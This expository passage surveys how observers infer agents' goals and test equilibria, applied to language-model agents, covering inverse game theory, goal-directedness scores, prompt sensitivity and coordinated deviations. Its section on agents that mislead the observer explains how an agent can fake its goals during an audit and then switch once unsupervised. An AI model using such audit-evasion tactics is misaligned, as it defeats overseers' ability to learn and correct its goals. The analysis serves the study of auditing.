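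Feik and colleagues compared the new method with an established one, which fits the conditions under which no agent could gain from a small change in its action, on 50 simulated games, each with 20 firms selling in 7 markets. Both methods predicted new equilibria almost perfectly when the data had almost no noise. Once the noise exceeded about 5% of the size of the observed actions, the older method's errors rose sharply, while the new method's grew slowly. When there was a lot of noise, more data made the older method worse. Feik and colleagues also point out that a method can predict perfectly and still get the parameters wrong if several sets of parameters fit the same behaviour, so good predictions alone don't justify removing all but one candidate.

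Goktas and colleagues likewise look for parameters under which the agents would gain as little as possible by switching strategies. They set up the search as a contest in which one side picks the parameters and the other picks the most profitable switches, and they prove that the search takes polynomial time for a large class of games. On real data from Spanish electricity markets, their approach predicted prices better than ARIMA, a standard statistical method for time series.

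The assumption about how agents behave can matter as much as the data. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) simulated two drivers who each either wait or go at a crossing. When a coordinator privately told each driver what to do, a new method that assumes a correlated equilibrium predicted 86.4% of decisions correctly, compared with 41.8% for an older method that makes the same assumption. Without the coordinator, neither method matched the drivers' behaviour well, but a logit model in which each driver reacts to the latest actions predicted 72.6% of decisions correctly.

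In a simpler test with known payoffs, the logit model was fitted to data from a correlated equilibrium. Its average error rose from 0.16 with 500 observations to 0.43 with 1,000, then fell to 0.13 with 2,000. The true parameters were between 0.3 and 0.7, so an error of 0.43 made the estimate nearly useless. If a learner assumes the wrong kind of behaviour, more data may not correct its estimates.

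### When the true goal is not on the list

Conclusions from a set that omits the true goal may be wrong, but behaviour can sometimes expose the omission. Suppose an auditor considers only MATCH and PREFER-X, but agent 2's goal is really DIFFER and it always answers X with Y. Neither candidate fits this behaviour, so the auditor learns that either the set omits agent 2's goal or agent 2 does not always play best responses.

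Allowing for mistakes makes this harder to notice. The logit model gives every behaviour a positive probability, so no observation strictly rules out any candidate. A MATCH agent with a positive λ answers X with Y less than half the time. The auditor's best fit to agent 2 would therefore be λ = 0, an agent that chooses at random, even though agent 2 is perfectly consistent. The auditor can catch the error by checking the fit, since a random agent would not answer Y every time.

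The margin condition protects against small omissions. Under every candidate goal in the small set, an agent at (X, X) would lose 2 by switching, so (X, X) remains an equilibrium if each agent's true payoffs are within 1 of some candidate on the list. This guarantee doesn't cover DIFFER, which is at a distance of 2 from both MATCH and PREFER-X, and no margin can protect against a goal unlike those the observer thought of.

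### Agents that mislead the observer

An agent that knows somebody is studying it may behave as if it had a different goal. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) work out how much a follower can gain this way when the leader learns the follower's payoffs by observing its responses or asking the follower directly.

Suppose agent 1 is MATCH and leads, and agent 2 is DIFFER. If agent 1 knows agent 2's goal, it commits to choosing X half the time. Agent 2 is then indifferent and, by the usual convention, breaks the tie in the leader's favour by choosing X. Agent 1 gets 1 and agent 2 gets 1/2. Now suppose agent 2 always behaves as if choosing Y against X were worth 2 to it, and choosing X against Y still worth 1. It then chooses X only if agent 1 chooses X at most a third of the time, so agent 1 does best by committing to X a third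 of the time. Agent 2 answers with X, and both agents get 2/3.

This is what agent 1 could have guaranteed itself without knowing anything about agent 2, so its research has gained it nothing. The main theorem of Birmpas and colleagues shows that the follower can bring about exactly the outcomes that give the leader at least this amount. The follower can also compute suitable false payoffs in polynomial time. Since its responses fit a genuine payoff table, checking them for consistency would not reveal the deception.

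The follower has less freedom if the leader considers only a few goals. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), the follower can imitate only types from a known set, and the leader chooses a policy that accounts for this. If agent 2 has to imitate MATCH or PREFER-X consistently, it must answer X with X. A DIFFER agent gets nothing from that answer, so it would do better to be honest.

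But an agent that is watched only for a while can stop pretending afterwards. A DIFFER agent that imitates MATCH gives up 1/2 in each watched round. If agent 1 then trusts it and always chooses X, the DIFFER agent gains 1/2 per round by choosing Y, until agent 1 reacts. Imitation is therefore worthwhile if the rounds of misplaced trust outnumber the watched ones. The incentive to pretend is strongest when a short audit is followed by long unsupervised use.

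### Choosing what to ask

An observer with limited time should look for the fact that would settle whether the profile in question is an equilibrium. In the large set, (X, X) is possible but not necessary. Finding out whether agent 2 is DIFFER would settle the matter. If it is, (X, X) is impossible. If it is not, the small set remains and (X, X) is necessary. Learning agent 1's goal would not help, since both of its candidate goals make X a best response to X. Asking whether agent 2 is MATCH would help only if the answer were yes.

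For any pure profile, each agent's candidate goals fall into two groups, those that make its action a best response and those that don't. Differences between goals in the same group don't affect whether the profile is an equilibrium. If one agent has goals in both groups and all the other agents' goals are in the first, we only need to ask which group that one agent's actual goal belongs to. The profile is an equilibrium if that goal is in the first group, and not if it is in the second.

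The observer may need more than one answer for some profiles, such as (Y, Y), which requires both agents to be MATCH. If the observer thinks that agent 1 is MATCH with probability 0.9 and that agent 2 is independently MATCH with probability 0.3, it should ask about agent 2 first. It can stop if the answer is no, so this order takes 1.3 questions on average, compared with 1.9 for the reverse order.

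The observer may not be able to trust the answers equally. A MATCH or PREFER-X agent has no reason to claim to be DIFFER, because it does best when its partner expects it to choose X. A DIFFER agent may well deny being one, for the same reason it would imitate MATCH during an audit. An admission is therefore good evidence that (X, X) won't last, but a denial needs support from something the agent doesn't control, such as its owner's instructions.

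## Whether AI systems meet the assumptions

The methods for narrowing a candidate set assume that each agent has a goal and acts on it. This is a familiar simplification for a person or a firm, but it is less obviously reasonable for a language model, which produces text piece by piece, or for an agent built by connecting such a model to tools. An equilibrium analysis also assumes that the goal stays the same, that the agent responds to incentives, that agents deviate one at a time, and that the modeller knows who the players are and what they can do. An AI system may meet only some of these assumptions.

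### Behaviour that a goal can predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG. For a given utility function, they consider agents at every level of competence that are otherwise as random as possible. When there is only one decision to make, these are agents that follow the logit model, with β in place of λ as the measure of their rationality. MEG measures how much better the best-fitting logit agent predicts the system's choices than random guessing does:

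MEG = max over β of E[ log p_β(d) − log(1/n) ].

Here d is the system's choice, p_β(d) is the probability that the logit agent makes that choice in the same situation, and n is the number of actions.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting logit agent also does so 80% of the time, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moved at random would score 0. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score. The score is also 0 for any utility function whose value the system's choices can't affect.

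In the format game, suppose agent 1 uses each format half the time, and agent 2 sees its choice and always copies it. Agent 2's MEG is 0.69 for MATCH and 0.05 for PREFER-X. It is also 0.69 for DIFFER, because β can be negative and an agent minimizing its payoff in the DIFFER table would also copy its partner. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making MEG negative for systems that do worse than chance. Equilibrium analysis needs that correction because a best response must serve the agent's own goal.

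When the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any function in a chosen set achieves. An observer can use it to check the set, because a low score means that none of the functions predicts the system's behaviour much better than chance, and equilibria computed from them probably won't either. But adding functions to the set never lowers the score, and if utilities may depend on the system's own actions in any way, every deterministic system gets the maximum. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would not be very insightful to score a language model on the text it outputs. Equilibria have the same problem, since admitting every utility function made every profile possible.

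Their experiments used a small grid in which an agent walks to a goal while wind pushes it towards a cliff. The agent's MEG fell as they made it move at random more often. When they enlarged the goal area, an optimal agent's score fell when measured against the true reward but stayed high when measured against the best-fitting utility function. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those, and an observer who picked the best-fitting goal would have picked one that was too narrow.

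### Goals in the eye of the beholder

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such score can be objective, because it measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Somebody has to decide which variables the goal may concern and how finely to describe them. For example, a mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger.

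They also object that MEG models a single decision maker. If two mice race for the same cheese, one mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, so the observer needs game theory to describe either of them. Using the score to justify a game-theoretic analysis is therefore circular if the game has not been played yet. If the agents have already played, the observer can avoid this by calculating each agent's expected payoffs from its partner's recorded behaviour, without assuming that anyone was in equilibrium.

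Inspecting an AI system's internals may not reveal its objective. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify a network's task from its weights. This is weak evidence about language models. The work they criticise relies on a network's activations while it runs, which may be more informative than its weights.

Much of this dependence on the observer is harmless here. It doesn't matter whether we describe an agent as wanting the formats to agree or as wanting a satisfied owner, as long as both descriptions rank the profiles in the same way. The dependence is a problem when two descriptions fit everything the agent has done so far but differ about a new situation. An observer then has to keep both in the candidate set.

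If no goal fits, there are no best responses to check, but an auditor can still test behaviour directly. An auditor who runs two agents together several hundred times and sees only X can be fairly confident that they rarely choose Y under those conditions. These runs don't show what either agent would do if its partner changed, which the auditor could have worked out from a payoff table.

### The same game in different words

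Two descriptions of a game are *payoff-equivalent* if they offer the same actions and payoffs under different names. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou et al., 2026) proposes testing whether a model chooses actions with the same probabilities under both. It illustrates the test with numbers read off the charts of an older experiment by Lorè and Heydari. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 trials when the prompt described a business meeting, and in about 296 of 300 when it described a conversation between friends. LLaMa-2's cooperation rate rose from 3% to 91%, and GPT-3.5's from 9% to 32%.

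In many games, a different story could change an agent's expectations about its partner without changing its goal. This can't explain a change in behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Either GPT-4 was not maximising the stated payoffs under one of the stories, or it was not maximising anything stable.

These models are now old, but newer ones are also sensitive to wording. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) presents models with realistic scenarios that have the structure of known games. Adding explicit payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken scenarios raised the share of equilibrium choices by 7.7 percentage points, averaged over 14 models, and lowered the share of choices that were best for the group by 10.6 points. These shifts are far smaller than GPT-4's, although the two experiments changed different things.

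*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also found that English prompts led to substantially more cooperation than Vietnamese ones, with gaps of up to 29 points. However, Mistral behaved much the same across languages, and Claude remained cooperative even when the prompt told it to be selfish. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku on three descriptions of the same bluffing game and found that the description had large effects, which differed between the models. Its results indicate at most the direction of the effects, because each condition had only ten games.

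Models' risk attitudes appear more consistent when the conditions stay exactly the same. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tested each model 90 times on each of several risky tasks, and the answers clustered tightly for most models and conditions. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw the options side by side or could reason before answering. It tentatively suggests that behaviour is stable when a scenario lets the model commit to a single norm, such as maximising expected value.

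If so, a game with clearly stated payoffs should produce steadier behaviour than a vague story. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, gives some support to this. Ambiguous instructions made the inputs that agents gave their tools 28% less consistent across identical runs, a larger effect than changing the model had.

A stable average across many agents can hide individual agents that keep changing their policy over time, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes. If half of a population chooses X in every round, each agent may be repeating the same choice, or every agent may be alternating. A partner that learns from experience by copying an agent's last choice would do well against agents that repeat their choice and badly against agents that alternate.

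Disturbing a small model's activations can also change its choices. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) added vectors associated with emotions to the activations of models with at most a few billion parameters. In three Qwen2.5 models, this significantly changed choices in 256 of 378 conditions. But random vectors seem to have moved choices about as far. For the smallest Llama model, the average shift was 39% of the possible range with emotion vectors and 40% with random ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these models are fragile than that emotions influence them.

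If a system's goal changes with the prompt, the modeller can treat its goal in each context as a separate candidate. If the system is MATCH under some prompts and DIFFER under others, (X, X) is then a possible equilibrium but not a necessary one. Payoffs inferred from past play apply only to contexts like those observed. The system's partner may not need that goal to be stable, though. A MATCH agent does best with X as long as the other agent chooses X at least a third of the time, even if those choices follow no consistent goal.

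### Responding to incentives

Models do well on the simplest test, which is to choose a dominant action. When *GT-HarmBench* removed the stories from 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time on average. But a player with a dominant action doesn't have to predict what its partner will do, so this result is weak evidence of how models play games that require prediction.

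Chicken is harder, because the best reply to a cooperator is to defect and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. In Lorè and Heydari's data, GPT-4 never cooperated under the business description and cooperated in 99% of trials under the friendly one, so two copies would almost always have made the same choice, and either would have gained by switching alone. In the stag hunt, where both players do best if both cooperate, GPT-4 cooperated in 82% of trials under one description and nearly 100% under the other, which is close to the better of that game's two pure equilibria. Equilibrium would therefore have predicted GPT-4's behavior well in the stag hunt and badly in Chicken.

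An experiment that checks whether an AI system plays an equilibrium of the stated payoffs tests the system's assumed goal and its rationality together. A system that fails may still respond to incentives but have a different goal. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that wants the highest total will cooperate with a cooperator, because that gives a total of 6 rather than 5.

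One could try to learn a model's goal by asking it to choose between outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, to choose between outcomes involving policies and lives saved in different groups. A utility function fitted to each model's choices predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the stated preferences were very coherent.

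The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations after being told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without seeing this promise. Work done for an outcome that the model ranked highly won 51.2% of comparisons against work done for one it ranked low, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The models could have done better, because work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons against work written without one. The promised outcome did affect their work when it was harmful, and that work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor.

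Perhaps the models did not believe that the sponsor was real, or that a better essay would affect the money. In either case, an equilibrium computed from their elicited utilities would have predicted more effort than they made. A safer way to find payoffs that predict behaviour in a game is to vary the incentives in that game and observe how behaviour changes.

Agents that respond imperfectly to incentives can still be close to equilibrium. If two MATCH agents each choose X 95% of the time, each gets about 1.81 and could get 1.90 by always choosing X. Neither can gain more than 0.1 by changing strategy, so they are in a 0.1-approximate equilibrium. This weaker condition allows for frequent small mistakes and rare large ones, but GPT-4's behaviour in Chicken does not meet it.

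### Predicting an unfamiliar agent

One can also predict agents' behavior without assuming equilibrium. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies two kinds of game. In one, two agents divide a sum of money that loses value with delay. In the other, a buyer and a seller with private valuations negotiate a price. The agents exchange messages as well as offers.

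Shapira and colleagues trained the predictor on games between 13 language models that all had the same instructions, then tested it on 91 agents that student teams had built for a competition. These agents all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but differed in their prompts, control logic and fixed rules. For each new agent, they gave the predictor up to 16 of the agent's earlier games, but never its prompt or code. The predictor's inputs were the game state, the conversation text and the internal activations of a small language model that had processed both.

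The score for predicting whether an agent would accept an offer was the probability that the predictor ranks a random accepted offer above a random rejected one, so guessing scores 0.5. With 16 earlier games, the best versions reached 0.83 in bargaining and 0.85 in negotiation. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash directly for a prediction scored 0.06 or 0.07 lower. In bargaining, adding the small model's activations cut the typical error in predicting an agent's next offer from $552 to $473 on a sum of $10,000.

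The agents clearly responded to their situation, since removing the structured facts about the game, such as the current offer and the round, lowered the negotiation score from 0.83 to 0.62 in one version of the predictor. This doesn't show that the agents played an equilibrium, or that an equilibrium model would have predicted them worse, because Shapira and colleagues did not test such a model. The predictor forecast the next move fairly well without assuming equilibrium. Such forecasts are less reliable when the rules or incentives change, which is when an equilibrium analysis would be most useful.

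### Deviating together

A Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Copies of one model might not deviate separately. An update changes all of them at once, and an argument that persuades one copy to switch is likely to persuade another that reads it in the same context. If two copies are deterministic and receive identical inputs, they always choose the same format, so checking whether one would gain by switching alone means considering an outcome that can't occur.

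Agents that can communicate may also change strategies together. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* both report the effects their titles describe. Studies cited in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) found that groups of language-model agents converged more strongly in simulated debates than groups of people did, and that agents assigned a role drifted back towards the model's default opinions. Agents that start with different instructions may therefore end up acting alike.

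Robert Aumann introduced a concept for such cases in 1959. A profile s is a *strong Nash equilibrium* if no group of agents has a joint deviation that makes all its members better off. That is, for every non-empty group S and every joint alternative a_S,

uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(a_S, s₋S) for at least one i in S,

where s₋S contains the choices of everyone outside the group. For groups of one, this is the ordinary Nash condition. Between two MATCH agents, (Y, Y) is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, because both gain by moving to X together. In the small candidate set, (X, X) is strong under every assignment, since it gives each agent its highest possible payoff.

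Links between the agents' goals, which made no difference to necessary equilibria, matter when agents can deviate jointly, because the modeller can no longer check one agent at a time. Suppose that each agent is either MATCH or its mirror image, which prefers Y to X. (Y, Y) is a necessary equilibrium. A joint move to X benefits both agents only if both are MATCH, so (Y, Y) is a strong equilibrium under the other three assignments. If evidence ruled out both agents being MATCH, (Y, Y) would be strong under every remaining assignment, even if either agent could still be MATCH.

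Strong equilibria often don't exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players gain by switching together from mutual defection to cooperation, and at every other profile at least one player gains by defecting alone. The condition may also be too strict for agents that can talk but can't make binding agreements, since each would gain by breaking an agreement to cooperate. A weaker concept, *coalition-proof equilibrium*, disregards joint deviations that some of the participants would gain by abandoning, so mutual defection satisfies it. It suits agents that decide separately better than it suits identical copies, which can't break an agreement one at a time.

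An equilibrium may only need to rule out profitable joint deviations by groups that could plausibly act together. Ten agents form 1,023 groups, but if they are split into two sets of five and share a prompt or communication channel only within each set, there are 62 groups to check. Sharing a model isn't enough to show that agents are linked, as the student-built agents show. A modeller who can't tell which agents are linked can still say that no agent gains by deviating alone, and can test for links by changing a shared prompt and counting how many agents change their behaviour.

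### Unlisted actions and players

Adding an action to a game can destroy an equilibrium, because an equilibrium choice must then do at least as well as one more alternative. Suppose agent 1 finds a converter that lets it use Y while its partner uses X, and that doing so is worth 3 to agent 1. Then (X, X) is no longer an equilibrium, and even someone with complete information about MATCH, PREFER-X and DIFFER could not have predicted this from that information.

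Experiments usually prevent such surprises by design. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, had small language models play games by writing text, and in 3% to 9% of rounds the text contained no valid action. In those rounds, they made the model pick from a list of valid actions. An agent with a browser and a command line has no such list. Deciding whether two actions are the same also takes judgement. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, fewer than 5% of the agents' written answers matched exactly across runs, even when the agents had used the same tools in the same order.

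A modeller can sometimes bound how much an agent could gain from missing actions without knowing what those actions are. Each agent gets 2 at (X, X), so if no unlisted action could give an agent more than 2.5, (X, X) is still a 0.5-approximate equilibrium. Without such a bound, the claim that (X, X) is an equilibrium holds only for the listed actions, and somebody has to enforce the list, for example by restricting the agents' permissions.

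It may also be unclear who the players are. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) defines a game in which the players choose prompts and language models then produce the actions. Suppose two owners with MATCH payoffs can each use a prompt that yields X 90% of the time or one that yields X 20% of the time. If both use the first prompt, each gets 1.63 on average, and an owner that switched would get 0.44, so the prompts are in equilibrium. The models' actions are not in equilibrium, because a model that always chose X would raise its owner's average to 1.80, but neither owner has a prompt that makes a model do this.

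Leaving out a player altogether is more serious, because if a third agent's choice affects the payoffs, two agents' choices that were an equilibrium without it can stop being one. They remain an equilibrium only if the third agent's choice doesn't affect the two agents' payoffs, or changes them by less than half the margin by which each agent's choice beats its alternatives.

### Equilibrium as a design standard

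A defender of these concepts can grant that equilibrium predicts the behaviour of present systems poorly and still use it to judge designs. On this view, the goals that matter are those of the agents' owners. A design passes if no owner would gain by replacing or reprogramming their agent, so nobody has to show that a language model has goals of its own. Behaviour that departs from equilibrium, such as GPT-4's in Chicken, then counts as a defect in the agent that someone can try to correct.

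Arumugam and colleagues use equilibrium in roughly this way. They train models to maximise

expected payoff − λₑ × exploitability − λ_c × collusion − λₓ × harm to others,

where the λs are weights chosen for each game. Exploitability is the extra payoff that a set of hostile opponents gets from playing the agent. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the opponents' advantage over the model Qwen 3.5-4B fell from 0.71 to 0 after 75 training steps. By the end of training it had risen to 0.85, worse than before training began. Gemma 4 reached 0 just by imitating expert play, and the further training raised its winnings while keeping the advantage at 0.

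An advantage of 0 means only that none of the chosen opponents could exploit the agent. An opponent outside that set might, so this isn't yet evidence of a Nash equilibrium. The paper includes penalties for collusion and harm to others because a cartel can be stable too. A designer who wants good outcomes as well as stable ones has to add conditions like these, or choose agents whose combined goals come close to the user's.

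The design standard requires fewer facts about the AI system, but it still requires the actions, the players, the groups that might deviate together and the owners' goals. Agents increasingly estimate those goals by asking a language model what a person would pay for something. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, and found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. A designer who relies on such estimates has a set of candidate goals for the owner as well.
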